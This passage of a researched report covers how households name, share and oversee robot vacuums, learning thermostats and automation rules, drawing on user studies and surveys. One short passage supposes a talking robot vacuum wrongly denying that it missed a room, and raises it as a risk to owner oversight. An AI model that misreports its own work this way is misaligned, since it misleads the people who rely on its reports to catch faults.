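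Some owners were just as patient with breakdowns. One woman had bought her first Roomba about five years earlier, when the product was new. The early models didn't last long, but she kept buying replacements, out of loyalty to the product rather than to a particular robot. Another household had become attached to one machine, Spot, and had reservations about exchanging it. This kind of attachment could lead an owner to keep a faulty robot too long.

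Usefulness could explain much of this patience. One disabled participant no longer had to ask his mother to clean for him, so he had a good reason to tolerate the robot's failures whether or not it had a name. The study also didn't compare the 21 people who had named their robots with the nine who hadn't, so it can't show whether those who had were more forgiving.

The keen participant in the Atlanta study who had renamed her Roomba Ricky was furious when it broke down, which fits the theory poorly. She blamed the researchers rather than Ricky, so she may have forgiven the robot. Even so, her reaction gives manufacturers little reason to expect that names will reduce complaints.

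### One name in nine homes

In the nine Swiss households, only one woman named her Roomba. She called it Elvis, and Fink and colleagues thought she did so more for fun than out of attachment. She kept it out of her painting room because she felt something so artificial disturbed the mood there. Her household used the robot only now and then and would not have bought one. None of the three households that adopted the robot permanently had named it.

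The 71-year-old woman who felt bad about letting her Roomba work alone was probably the most attached person in the study. She talked to it and compared it to her dog. Before going on holiday, she phoned the researchers because she worried it would lack attention, and asked whether she should lend it to a neighbour. But she never named it, and she stopped using it after about three months.

Fink and colleagues concluded that social behaviour towards the robot was rare and short-lived. They thought none of their participants saw it as a social being, and nobody customised it. These findings differ sharply from those of the forum study, but Sung's group had selected owners who were attached to their robots, while the Swiss participants only had to be interested in trying one.

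Neither study can show how common naming is. The forum study's 70% comes from people chosen partly for their fondness for their robots, and the other study's nine households are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if 30% of all households named their robots, about a fifth of random samples of nine would include one such household or none.

### How common are names?

Figures from larger surveys fall between those of the two studies. Bitkom's *Roboternutzung in Deutschland* (2020), from the German digital industry association, covers people who use robots for housework or gardening. Two Swiss surveys, the University of Lucerne's *Smart Products Report 2022* (2022) and the University of St.Gallen's *Smart Products Report 2025* (2025), asked about smart products in general. Manufacturers give higher figures. The trade magazine ERT reported a survey by Shark, which sells robot vacuums. *Investigating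 the Effect of Nicknaming on Perceived Control Over Autonomous Products* (Zimmermann, de Bellis and Hofstetter, 2020) quotes an estimate by iRobot's chief executive.

| Source | Whom the figure covers | Share who gave a name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bitkom, 2020 | German users of household robots | 19% |
| University of Lucerne, 2022 | Swiss users of smart products | 29% |
| University of St.Gallen, 2025 | Swiss users of smart products | 36% |
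| Shark, reported by ERT | British owners of robot vacuums | More than 50% |
| iRobot's chief executive, quoted by Zimmermann and colleagues | Roomba customers | About 90% |

The German figure is the most useful because it concerns household robots, although nearly as many of those users had a robot mower as a robot vacuum. The robots' names included Saugi, from the German for "suck", and Mähfisto, a pun on mowing and Mephisto. The Swiss figures rose from 24% in 2020, but they also cover owners of smart televisions and watches, so they don't show how many robot vacuums have names. In the 2025 survey, only 8% saw a smart product as a family member.

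The manufacturers' figures are best treated as marketing. ERT's article on the Shark survey omits the number of respondents and how the company found them. It quotes Shark's UK managing director, who hoped to strengthen customers' connections with their robots. iRobot's figure may depend on what counts as a name. Ctrl.blog's *Top 15 Roomba names*, based on data from iRobot's app, lists the default name, "Roomba", first. A count of every named robot in the app would therefore include owners who never chose a name, though it isn't clear that the chief executive's estimate came from such a count.

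People seem to name robot vacuums more often than ordinary ones. In *Cleaning with Dustin Bieber*, Zimmermann, De bellis and colleagues found a nickname in 12% of tweets about robot vacuums and 1% of tweets about traditional ones. People who tweet about their vacuum cleaner may be unusual, but that applies to both groups.

### Does the name cause the patience?

Owners of named robots could be more patient even if naming had no effect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 owners are enthusiasts, of whom 70% name their robot and 80% would keep it after a breakdown, named or not. Of the other 800, 10% name theirs and 50% would keep it. These numbers are invented, but the overall naming rate they imply, 22%, is plausible.

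| | Named the robot | Did not name it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enthusiasts who would keep it | 112 of 140 | 48 of 60 |
| Others who would keep it | 40 of 80 | 360 of 720 |
| All who would keep it | 152 of 220 (69%) | 408 of 780 (52%) |

A survey of these owners would find that those who named their robots were 17 percentage points more likely to keep them, even though naming had no effect. To separate the effect of naming from that of enthusiasm, researchers have to randomly assign which owners name their robots.

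Stoner, Loken and Stadler Blank (2018), in *The Name Game*, studied the effect of naming everyday objects. In their first experiment, they gave students a yellow stress ball to squeeze every day and asked half of them to name it. Four weeks later, the 40 students who returned said how much money they would want for the ball. Those who had named it asked for $4.07 on average, and the others asked for $2.67. Naming accounted for about 10% of the variation in prices after the researchers transformed them to reduce the influence of very high ones.

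In a second experiment, 200 students saw pictures of a blue stapler. Those who named it themselves rated their willingness to buy it at 4.49 out of 7, compared with 3.50 among those who saw it without a name. They also felt more strongly that the stapler was theirs, although this feeling was weak in every group. When the researchers supplied the name, either "Blue" or "Steve", the ratings were not significantly higher than with no name. On this evidence, the default name in a robot's app probably has little effect.

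A name the owner chooses can therefore make an object seem more valuable. But none of these objects failed, and people can value something more without being more forgiving of its faults. An owner who values a robot more may be more willing to repair it, or more disappointed when it leaves dirt on the carpet.

### Names and the feeling of control

Zimmermann and colleagues studied the naming of autonomous products, first by surveying 8,860 newsletter subscribers of a company that distributes a smart kitchen device. Customers who used a nickname for the device were more satisfied with it, described using it as more cooperative, and used it more. Some may have named it because they already liked it and used it often, which a survey of any size cannot rule out.

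The researchers then ran an online experiment about a robot vacuum with 138 participants. Those in the nickname condition felt more in control of the robot than the others and were more likely to want to use it. The estimated effect on the feeling of control was 0.46, apparently in points on a seven-point scale, which is noticeable but not large. The researchers concluded that feeling in control made people with a collaborative personality more willing to use the robot. That conclusion is less secure, because the main statistic printed for it lies outside its own confidence interval, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

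In a later conference abstract, *Meet Robbie* (2022), Zimmermann, de Bellis and colleagues report that nicknames make people feel more in control and value autonomous products more. According to Zimmermann's CV, the full paper was still being prepared for a third round of journal review in October 2025. The research is aimed at companies that want people to adopt these products. In *Smart Product Breakthroughs Depend on Customer Control*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, members of the group tell managers that social relationships with smart products can make up for a loss of control.

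Naming a robot doesn't give its owner any more control over it, because the buttons, sensors and error messages stay the same. If the name makes the owner feel in charge, they might use the robot more confidently or check it less often. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test what happened when the robot made a mistake.

### Human-like machines and blame

The most direct evidence on blame comes from *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), in which Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested whether human-like features increased people's trust in a self-driving car. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*, participants with the human-like car trusted it more, had a more relaxed heart-rate response to an accident scenario, and blamed the car less.

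This supports the idea that human-like features can make people more forgiving, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a name, because the car also had a voice and a gender (Waytz, Slate, 2014). The voice may account for most of the effect. The result also may not apply to robot vacuums, since a car accident is a single dramatic event and a vacuum may miss the same corner every day for a year.

Describing a machine in human terms does not always have an effect. *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* tested this with an industrial robot and 51 participants. Those given a human-like description did not see the robot as significantly more human-like than those given a technical one, and did not trust it more at the start. Because the description did not create the intended impression, we can infer little from the result about robots that people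 do see as human-like.

People may still judge robots more harshly than they judge other people. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 54.8% of participants were less forgiving of robots' errors than of humans', while 25.8% were more forgiving. About 84% reported greater trust after the robot admitted its errors and apologised. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 31 people. Every participant saw the robot make errors, so the higher trust could have come from getting used to the robot rather than from the apology.

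### Robots that talk about their mistakes

The owner of a beeping 2007 Roomba had to imagine its character, but a talking robot can supply some of that character itself. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) uses a robot vacuum to explain the difference. Designers of a plain round vacuum don't present it as human-like, even if people read intentions into its movements. If they program it to say "I love to vacuum!", they present it as having a self and feelings. They can partly correct this by adding a reminder that it is a robot and cannot really love anything.

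Designers are also looking for ways to keep people's goodwill after a robot makes an error. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) investigated whether a robot could benefit from swearing when it made a mistake. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan an online experiment comparing humorous and ordinary apologies in a simulated warehouse. They expect humorous apologies to restore more trust than ordinary ones after minor errors, but to lose this advantage or even backfire after serious ones. At home, a joke might work after a robot misses a crumb, but probably not after it spreads pet mess across the carpet.

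*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* found that a robot's apologies and denials were more effective when people saw it as having conscious experience. Seeing it as acting intentionally made no such difference. The effect on denials is more worrying for owner oversight, because an owner who thought a talking vacuum had feelings might be more inclined to believe it when it wrongly denied missing a room.

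### Does a fond owner notice more?

The forum participants looked after their robots well. Some ran them several times a day to see how much dust they picked up, and one man put dust in front of his new Roomba to test whether it vacuumed. But the participants were enthusiasts, and the study doesn't show that people with named robots checked them more often than other enthusiasts did.

Seeing character in a robot could also make its faults easier to excuse. Some participants thought that getting stuck on particular furniture, missing a certain spot or hitting the same wall was part of their robot's personality. One man called one of his two Roombas "more crazy" because it ran into things and went where it shouldn't, while the other seemed to him to know what it was doing, though he understood that their software was much the same. A dirty sensor can also make a robot bump into walls, and an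 owner who attributes the bumping to personality may never clean the sensor.

Naming may therefore encourage people to care for a robot and complain less about it, but no experiment described here tested whether it helps them notice errors. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of new owners to name their robots, then partly blocking every robot's filter after a few months. If the owners who had named their robots found the blockage sooner, naming would have improved their oversight. If they were happier with the robot but no quicker to find the blockage, naming would have benefited the manufacturer more than it improved the cleaning.

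## Who in the household looks after the machine?

In most households, one person ends up in charge of the robot and the others have little to do with it. Some of the earliest field research suggested instead that a robot would draw the whole family into cleaning.

### A robot or a stick vacuum

In 2006 Forlizzi and DiSalvo published a four-month study of American households with a Roomba. According to Schneiders and colleagues, Forlizzi and DiSalvo found that a robot could turn vacuuming from a boring chore into a social activity. They also found that how a robot was introduced to a home could strongly affect who used it and who felt responsible for it.

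*How robotic products become social products* (Forlizzi, 2007) compared the Roomba with an ordinary handheld stick vacuum that cleaned about as well. Three families in Pennsylvania received a Roomba and three received the stick vacuum. The families kept diaries, took photos and checked in with the researchers over a year.

Live Science reports that more men and more young people cleaned in the Roomba homes, often in pairs, while the stick vacuum changed nobody's routine. With the Roomba, older women stopped cleaning at planned times and cleaned when they saw a need, and younger people cleaned more often.

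The comparison with the stick vacuum families makes the result more convincing, because they kept diaries too. If being studied were enough to make more people clean, more people should have cleaned in both groups. But a stick vacuum is much less novel than a robot, and three families in each group are too few to show what most households would do.

Even when more people take part, they may not share the responsibility. In one family, a 13-year-old gradually took over the Roomba and eventually moved it into her bedroom. Her mother was delighted that her daughter now cleaned her own room every week without being nagged. Anyone who wanted to use the robot in the living room presumably had to get it from her.

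### One person in charge

The Danish researchers found much less sharing. In 17 of the 20 households with more than one person, the same person was always responsible for the robot, and the others had very little to do with it.

In two of these households, the partner at home sometimes wanted the floor cleaned while the partner in charge of the robot was out. The one at home called or texted the other, who started the robot remotely, even though both had the app and the one at home could have pressed the button on the robot. One owner said they had several such messages on their phone, and their partner nodded in agreement.

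The three exceptions were probably the households where Schneiders and colleagues interviewed both partners because both considered themselves users. Two of these couples had borrowed their robot for ten days, and the researchers had introduced it to everyone in the home so that nobody would feel singled out as responsible for it. The sharing in these homes fits what Forlizzi and DiSalvo had found, but ten days may also be too short for one partner to take over. Sharing can last, however, since the third couple had owned robots for eight years.

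The Swiss study offers another hint that the introduction matters. Two of its six families unpacked and assembled the Roomba together. In two others, one person read out instructions while the rest put the parts together, and in the remaining two, the parents watched the children do it. Only the two families that worked together adopted the robot for good. If the unpacking had nothing to do with adoption, there would be a 1 in 15 chance of this match. The link is worth following up, but the researchers weren't testing this idea, and families that do things together may differ in other ways.

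One of the two families that unpacked the robot together later divided the work. The mother ran it during the day, and the father emptied its dust bin in the evening so that she could use it again the next morning.

### Women, men and the robot

In the Swiss cleaning diaries, women ran the robot in 67% of the 178 runs for which Fink and colleagues knew the user, and men in 23%. Men did 14% of the vacuuming with an ordinary vacuum, so the robot involved them a little more. One mother explained that "since my husband never vacuums it's only me using it". People of all ages helped the robot at first, but they soon helped less, and the researchers concluded that a robot does not profoundly change who cleans.

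A larger American survey, reported in *Housewives or Technophiles?* by Sung, Grinter and colleagues, found a more even split, with 139 women and 132 men among the primary users. It was conducted online with 379 Roomba owners, most of whom had seen a post about it on Craigslist's San Francisco page. Of the men who lived with somebody else, 89 were primary users, and only 27 had been responsible for vacuuming before. The other 62 had apparently taken on a job that somebody else used to do, or that nobody did regularly.

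This is better evidence that men will run a robot than that they take over the cleaning. A man may start the Roomba every morning while his partner still vacuums the stairs and corners by hand. People who answer a Roomba survey are also likely to be the ones in their household who use the robot. The Swiss diaries recorded who did each job, which is a better measure, but they covered only nine households.

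Gifts followed the older pattern, going more often to women than to men. Of the 87 people in the survey who had given someone a Roomba, 41 had given one only to women, seven only to men, and the rest to both. Some had given one for Mother's Day, but nobody mentioned Father's Day.

In the Danish study, most of the people who said they were mainly responsible for the robot were men. This may be partly because the study recruited through Facebook groups. Unlike the Swiss Roombas, the Danish robots had apps and links to voice assistants, which may appeal more to the person who already looks after the household's gadgets. *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home* (2019), a study of 31 early adopters in Australia, reports lower uptake of smart home technology among women.

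The pattern also varies between countries. *Adaptation Profiles in First-Time Robot Users* (Montalván, Shin and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which mothers appeared to be the most common users of household robots in South Korea and Turkey.

Whoever runs the robot sees its faults more clearly. Swiss women, who used it most, rated its intelligence at 3.4 out of seven on average, while men rated it at 4.5. The difference was not statistically significant, but men and women also tended to give different reasons. Men tended to mention that the robot could detect obstacles and recharge itself, while women tended to mention the dirt it left behind. One woman said that it couldn't be smart because it didn't see where the dirt was. These reasons suggest that someone who admires the robot's navigation but rarely cleans the floor may be slower to notice that it cleans badly.

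### Who installs it and who holds the account

Smart homes with several connected devices show a similar division of labour. In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) used interviews and experience sampling (brief questions asked during everyday life) to study how 18 participants and their households chose, installed and used devices and dealt with breakdowns. According to Schneiders and colleagues' summary, one person was typically responsible for the technology, usually because the others lacked the interest or technical ability.

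*We Just Use What They Give Us* calls the people who add new functions to a smart home "pilot users" and the others "passenger users". A survey and one-hour interviews suggested that this division was common in shared homes. The homes reflected the pilots' values, which made it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives.

Household members who didn't install a smart device can also lose control they used to have. Anyone in a room can use an ordinary light switch, but Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, warn that the person who installs a smart device may be able to block others from functions they could once operate physically.

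People can be excluded without anyone intending it. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) studied how people manage homes in which several apps control the same devices. In a talk on the paper, the researchers quote a participant who said his wife couldn't change a routine if he had added it in one particular app. He also said that one app showed a device's history and another did not. A couple who use different apps may therefore have different evidence about what the same machine has done.

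When a device fails in such a home, the passenger may know that something is wrong but lack the password, the right app or any idea how the pilot set it up. The pilot may not remember either. Another participant in the 2026 study said they had to relearn how to set a routine every time.

### Children, older people and visitors

Children can often start a robot before they can judge whether doing so is safe. Even infants in the Swiss homes switched on the Roomba, and they enjoyed its sound. Younger children preferred it to the ordinary vacuum, but teenagers stopped using it after one try, unlike the American 13-year-old who took hers to her room.

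One Swiss family tried to keep its small child away from the robot by running it downstairs at night. The noise woke the parents, so they switched to starting it when they left the house for a walk. This kept the child and the robot apart, but nobody was there to rescue the robot.

Older people may benefit from a robot and still depend on somebody else to set it up. Two women in the Swiss study, aged 62 and 71, avoided their ordinary vacuum because it was heavy, and they liked how light the Roomba was. But the older participants did not know how to assemble its charging station. The 71-year-old already relied on younger friends for help with her computer and phone. If somebody like her were given a modern robot, a son or daughter in another town might hold the account and get the alerts.

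Paid cleaners and guests have even less say. Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *I would have to evaluate their objections*, use the term "incidental users" for people who encounter smart devices that somebody else owns, controls and configures. They ran five focus groups on the privacy tensions between these people and the owners. For example, if a robot vacuum has a live camera, like the one the Danish researchers lent out, an owner checking on it from work might also see the cleaner, who may not know about the camera.

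Four of the nine Swiss households paid for a cleaning service, which made no clear difference to how much they used the robot. The study did not cover how the cleaners dealt with the robot. A cleaner who finds it stuck under a bed can easily free it but may find it harder to decide whether to restart it, and the owner may never hear that it got stuck.

### Less work or different work?

A robot can reduce the work of vacuuming and still leave a household with as much to do, because people start to clean more often. About half of the Danish participants said they no longer needed to vacuum by hand. But some households whose robots could mop went from mopping about once a month to several times a week, or daily. In the American survey, the number of households that cleaned every day rose from 22 to 37 after they got a Roomba.

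A hypothetical household used to spend 40 minutes a week vacuuming by hand, including clearing the floor. With a robot, it spends five minutes clearing the floor before each run and ten minutes a week on upkeep.

| Minutes of work a week | Vacuuming by hand, once a week | Robot, once a week | Robot, every day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuuming | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearing the floor | Included above | 5 | 35 |
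| Upkeep | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 15 | 45 |

The robot saves this household 25 minutes a week if they still clean the floor only once a week. Running it six times a week saves no time, and running it seven times takes five minutes more than they spent before. A floor cleaned daily may be well worth the extra five minutes. But if everyone gets used to it, a week's dust will start to look like neglect, and running the robot less often will no longer feel like an option.

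The total also doesn't show who does the work. Suppose one partner used to do all the vacuuming and now looks after the app and the upkeep, while the other clears the floor each morning. The first partner has gained half an hour a week and the other has lost 35 minutes. If a researcher interviews only the first partner, that person can truthfully say the robot saves a lot of time.

The Danish owners' view that the new work was worthwhile may not be shared by everyone in their households. Schneiders and colleagues concluded that the kind of work probably mattered more to the owners than the amount, but in most households they had spoken only to the person in charge of the robot. That person may well do the preparation too, and some clearly did, but a partner who disliked picking things up for the robot would have had little chance to say so.

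Vacuuming is also a small part of housework. Only about a tenth of the cleaning tasks in the Swiss diaries involved the ordinary vacuum, while 23% were laundry, folding or ironing and 19% were washing dishes or loading the dishwasher. Even a robot that did all the vacuuming without help would leave most of a household's cleaning to people, and in the Swiss homes women did most of it.

### When the person in charge is out

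The person at home with a robot can usually stop it without the app, by pressing a button or picking it up, but correcting what it does is harder. If the robot drags a curtain off its rail every Monday at ten, somebody has to change the schedule or draw a no-go zone, which only the account holder may be able to do. Until then, the person at home has to keep putting the curtain back up.

Even restarting a mower can require someone who knows its PIN. A guest without the PIN for Verne's mower could have taken a spade off the lawn but could not have restarted the mower.

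Information can also end up with the wrong person. When the robot gets stuck, the alert may go to the partner at the office, while the partner at home notices only that the noise has stopped. The partner at the office may also see a map of a completed run when there are still crumbs on the carpet. The household learns from the run only if the two tell each other what they saw.

Dividing the work can therefore make masking worse. If one partner picks up the socks and the other checks the app, the one checking the app sees a long list of successful runs but may not know why they succeeded. The same applies if a cleaner tidies the floor before the robot starts. The person who decides where the robot may go, or whether it runs unattended, could then know the least about what it can't do.

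Sharing the account would help with some of this, but it would not have been enough for the two Danish couples. Both partners had the app, yet the one at home still texted the other to start the robot. They may have found this convenient, and it hardly matters who starts a vacuum. Relying on the other partner would matter more if the robot were smearing pet mess across the floor and the one at home had never stopped it before.

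A household can deal with this with little effort by having somebody else look after the robot now and then. If the other partner clears the floor, starts the run, frees the robot when it gets stuck and empties the bin, they will know how to do it when they are alone with the machine. The partner who is normally in charge may also find out how much clearing up the robot needs.

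## How do owners manage thermostats, automated routines and voice assistants?

When a robot vacuum fails, it often gets stuck or leaves visible dirt, but a thermostat's mistake may go unnoticed, such as keeping the house a few degrees too warm while everyone is out for the afternoon.

The two machines also need different information. A vacuum's sensors detect walls and furniture, which mostly stay where they are. A learning thermostat has to infer what people want from their behaviour, and people turn the heating up for many reasons, such as a cold, a guest or a window left open. Owners adapt by changing the schedule, how they speak to the machine, or what they expect of it, since clearing a floor doesn't help here.

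### What a learning thermostat learns

The Nest was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes two automatic functions of the original model. Auto-Schedule built a heating and cooling schedule in about a week from the temperatures people chose, and kept revising it as they made further changes. Auto-Away switched to an energy-saving temperature set by the owner when a motion sensor in the wall unit had detected no movement for about two hours.

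Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away both depend on assumptions that can be wrong. Auto-Schedule works well only if people want the same temperature again at the same time. Auto-Away treats the house as empty if nobody walks past the thermostat, so somebody who spends the afternoon reading in another room may end up cold.

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households between February and September 2012. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks and sent in weekly screenshots of the schedule and the Energy History, which shows when the heating or cooling had run. The screenshots gave the researchers data from the machine itself, which the Atlanta study of Roombas lacked. But eight of the ten diarists had owned their Nest thermostat for less than three weeks, so the diaries mostly cover the period when it was still new to them.

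Eighteen of the 19 people in charge of the thermostats were men, and nine of the 19 designed or developed software. If they struggled to understand the Nest, less technical owners probably would too.

Most participants liked the new thermostat, largely because it looked good and they could control it from a phone. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than adjust it. Participants were less impressed by the new thermostat's automatic functions.

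### How owners misread it

One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. When his pregnant daughter came to stay, the family turned the temperature down for her, and the thermostat added the change to its schedule. He told the researchers, "I can't train it to make different assumptions."

Other owners were unsure what the thermostat had learned, or whether it was still learning. One software developer, who lived with two other people, wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse it, and what it did when several people made changes. The instructions contained little information about this.

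Owners came up with their own explanations for what their thermostats did, and these were sometimes wrong. In one home, the Nest's Auto-Away feature kept switching on while people were in, so they pressed the thermostat to show they were home. When Auto-Away later stopped switching on often enough, the owner suspected that they had corrected it too many times. Months later he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. Another man deleted temporary changes that had ended up in his schedule, and his Nest then stopped updating the schedule. He didn't know why, but thought it was probably his own fault.

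A third man was working at home when he noticed the room getting warmer. Auto-Away had switched on, and the temperature had reached about 80°F (27°C). He turned the function off but wasn't sure this would solve the problem, so he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had been running all day while he was out. He still left Auto-Away off because he expected it to go wrong again.

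He noticed the first problem within hours because it made him hot, but he couldn't feel the second because he wasn't there. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy at some point because Auto-Away didn't switch on while they were out. In one, it failed for several days during the hottest week before anyone noticed.

### Correcting the schedule

Nine participants said the Nest thermostat remembered their settings well enough, while eight said it learned badly. Many of the satisfied participants kept regular hours or rarely changed the temperature. The learning feature therefore seems to have worked best for people who could most easily have used a fixed schedule instead.

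Even satisfied owners sometimes had to correct the schedule by hand. One participant deleted a series of small changes that the Nest thermostat had scheduled throughout the day. Another kept changing the temperature in the first week because it was fun, then found the schedule "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. A father of two set the whole schedule himself because he thought his family chose wasteful temperatures and didn't want the Nest to learn from them.

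Households that do this are changing their own behaviour to avoid disrupting the machine, much as they pick up socks before running a robot vacuum. Both adjustments can hide the machine's limits.

Yang and Newman suggested letting owners mark a change as an exception so that the thermostat would not learn from it. That would have helped the family with the visiting daughter. But the researchers pointed out that people may not know at the time whether a change is exceptional. Someone who turns up the heating on the first cold evening of autumn may not know whether they will want the same the next day.

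### A year later

Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, went back to nine of the 19 households in August and September 2013, when the owners had had their Nests for 12 to 21 months. Many of the 15 people interviewed couldn't remember when they had last checked the schedule or the Energy History, and many had not done so for at least six months. Only two said explicitly that they still paid attention to save energy.

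Most of these owners still adjusted the temperature by hand. MIT Technology Review reported in 2014 that, according to Nest, owners touched the thermostat an average of 1.6 times a day. This is consistent with the interviews, since someone can turn up the temperature every evening without ever looking at the schedule.

When the researchers asked participants to look at their schedules and energy histories for the interview, people in four of the nine households discovered that their thermostat wasn't doing what they had thought.

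One of them, the man who had walked past his thermostat every hour, now set it to "Away" by hand when he left for the weekend. But the Away temperature was 80°F, while his usual setting for an empty house was 85°F, so pressing the button made the air conditioning run more. He had never changed the Away setting and didn't know why it was 80°F. Another man checked his phone after leaving home on a Friday and saw that the Nest was in Away mode, but it later came on and cooled the empty house. In a third home, a woman said the Nest knew what temperature the family liked at different times of day. Her husband then found that one of their two thermostats had no schedule.

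Yang and colleagues thought these people would not have noticed the problems without the interviews. One owner, who had not checked his schedule for about a year, said he had faith in the Nest partly because "it's fancy and it lights up when you put your hand near it". The light shows that the thermostat can detect a hand, but it is not evidence that the schedule is any good.

Four households out of nine is too small a sample to give a general rate, and the other ten from the first study did not take part. But the problem also occurs with ordinary thermostats. Among 16 people the researchers studied who had them, one woman forgot to turn the heating back up from 64°F to 70°F (18°C to 21°C) when she got home, and realised only when her husband had complained of the cold two days in a row.

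Owners had some reason to stop checking, since they were comfortable and a better schedule may have saved them little. One woman learned that her Nest had been running while she was out. She said she might start checking it before leaving for the day, then quickly admitted that she wouldn't. A daily check is a lot to ask, but the interviews suggest that looking at the history once a year, ideally after a weekend away, could catch mistakes that had lasted for months.

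### Does automated heating save energy?

Most of Yang and Newman's participants had expected the Nest to save energy, but many couldn't say whether it had. One suspected that playing with it so much had cost him an extra $300. Another saw in the Energy History that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day. After he raised the temperature by one degree, it ran for only six or seven. Some of that drop could have come from a change in the weather, which is hard for one household to rule out.

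*A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports on a trial of the Nest thermostat that two public power organisations ran in Pasco, Washington, between 2013 and 2015. Average indoor temperatures fell, heat pumps ran for less time, and the average home saved a significant amount of energy. But savings varied widely between homes, so an owner can't assume that the average applies to their own. Some people chose lower temperatures after getting the thermostat, while others chose higher ones.

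Based on the meter readings, the Nest also seemed to change how the heat pumps cycled on and off. Few owners would have noticed this, let alone known whether it was an improvement.

Remote control of a thermostat has limits, because people still have to remember to use it and know the right setting. Koehler, Ziebart and colleagues (2013) gave ten people a system that showed their energy use and let them control their thermostat remotely, and followed them for three months. The participants appreciated the remote control and managed their heating with 78.8% accuracy, a 6.3% improvement over not having the system. Without it, their accuracy would have been 72% to 74%, depending on whether the 6.3% is in percentage points or a relative gain. The system therefore removed only about a fifth of the errors.

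### Rules that misfire

Some owners would rather set their home's routines themselves than have the system learn them. They can write trigger-action rules, which take the form "if this happens, do that" and can include a condition, such as "and it is after sunset".

An automation rule can look right and still fail. For example, a family might write, "If the living room rises above 26°C while somebody is home, turn on the fan."

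1. At noon, the temperature passes 26°C. Everyone is out, so the system leaves the fan off.
2. At six, the family comes home to a room at 29°C.
3. The fan stays off, because the temperature passed 26°C hours ago and hasn't done so again.

The family meant "whenever the room is hot and we are in", which is a state, but the system responded only to an event, the moment the room became hot. They could fix this by adding a second rule that checks the temperature when somebody arrives. But first they have to work out that the original rule is at fault, and they may well think the fan is faulty instead.

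Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, tested whether people could foresee such problems. They identified ten classes of error, involving timing, the order of events, and mistaken expectations. They showed 153 people online ready-made rules, half of which contained an error. For most classes, people found it harder to predict what a rule would do when it contained an error.

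This matters because an owner who could predict how a faulty rule would behave would probably not switch it on. Owners at home have the advantage of seeing what a rule does and learning from it. But the participants were concentrating on rules in front of them, while an owner may have to make sense of a rule they wrote a year ago and have forgotten.

Rules that are sensible individually can also conflict. In an example from a separate study summarised in the NSF Public Access Repository, one rule locks the door and another unlocks it in response to the same trigger, so the owner may believe that the door is locked when it isn't. Researchers asked 447 people to state what their home should and shouldn't do, and to find and correct problems in rules. In some scenarios, more than 90% wrote a suitable statement, and in others nobody did. Participants didn't always mind the patterns that checking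 tools flag as undesirable.

Software can detect two rules that contradict each other, but it can't detect that somebody forgot to add "after six o'clock" without information about what they wanted. With AutoTap, a system described in the same repository, people state a requirement and the software writes or repairs the rules to meet it. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote the rules themselves. Another system, Trace2TAP, suggests rules based on what people do by hand. When somebody manually reverses an automated action, it proposes a changed rule. The Nest also learned from people's corrections, but it changed the schedule without asking. Trace2TAP's researchers tested it in offices, where people may have been more willing to review suggestions than they would be at home.

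Researchers have studied how people repair rules less than how they write them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call their paper, *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, the first study to follow the whole process of finding and fixing a fault.

### Living with an automated home

Brush, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Home Automation in the Wild*, visited 14 households with home automation and asked about their long-term experience, good and bad. They identified four barriers to wider use, including the cost of ownership, inflexibility and the difficulty of managing the system. Cheap plugs and bulbs have since lowered the price of getting started, but a rule written for an ordinary weekday still doesn't adjust when a child is off school.

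In the longest study, *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability*, Jakobi and colleagues (2018) gave 12 households smart-home systems to maintain themselves and followed them for two years. At first, participants used a web dashboard to find out in detail how the system worked and what it was doing. Later they preferred phones or displays in the home, and paid attention to the system only when something was going wrong. The researchers call this "management by exception".

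Checking on a device only when something seems wrong is much like waiting for a robot vacuum to report that it is stuck, and owners can miss less obvious problems either way. The owners in the Nest follow-up also managed by exception, and they didn't notice the wasted energy because nothing seemed wrong. Jakobi and colleagues concluded that a system should explain its actions in terms of people's activities and routines, even if the explanation is technically incomplete. For example, "the heating came on because someone got home early" would help most households more than a list of sensor readings.

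*Control in Context* surveyed 43 people who each had at least four smart devices. Of these, 65% said a device had failed to work as intended at least once, and 28% said this had happened repeatedly. A third reported connection failures, and 21% said a device had failed to carry out a task correctly. When something failed, half restarted the device, while only 12% contacted technical support.

The failures made some owners more cautious about automation. A third of those surveyed used routines, but one participant relied on them only in the room where the family's animals lived. Another opened the app straight after turning on the heating to make sure it had come on. Checking the app is more work than using a wall dial, but it lets the owner catch a failed command before the house gets cold.

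### Repeating, rephrasing and retreating

A voice assistant's mistakes are often obvious within seconds. For example, someone asks for the kitchen light, the bedroom light comes on, and they ask again in different words. In the survey for *Control in Context*, 51% of participants controlled devices by voice, and 23% reported that a device had misinterpreted a command. *5 Ways To Fix Alexa's Most Frustrating Problems* (Wait, 2026) still lists having to repeat a simple request as a problem.

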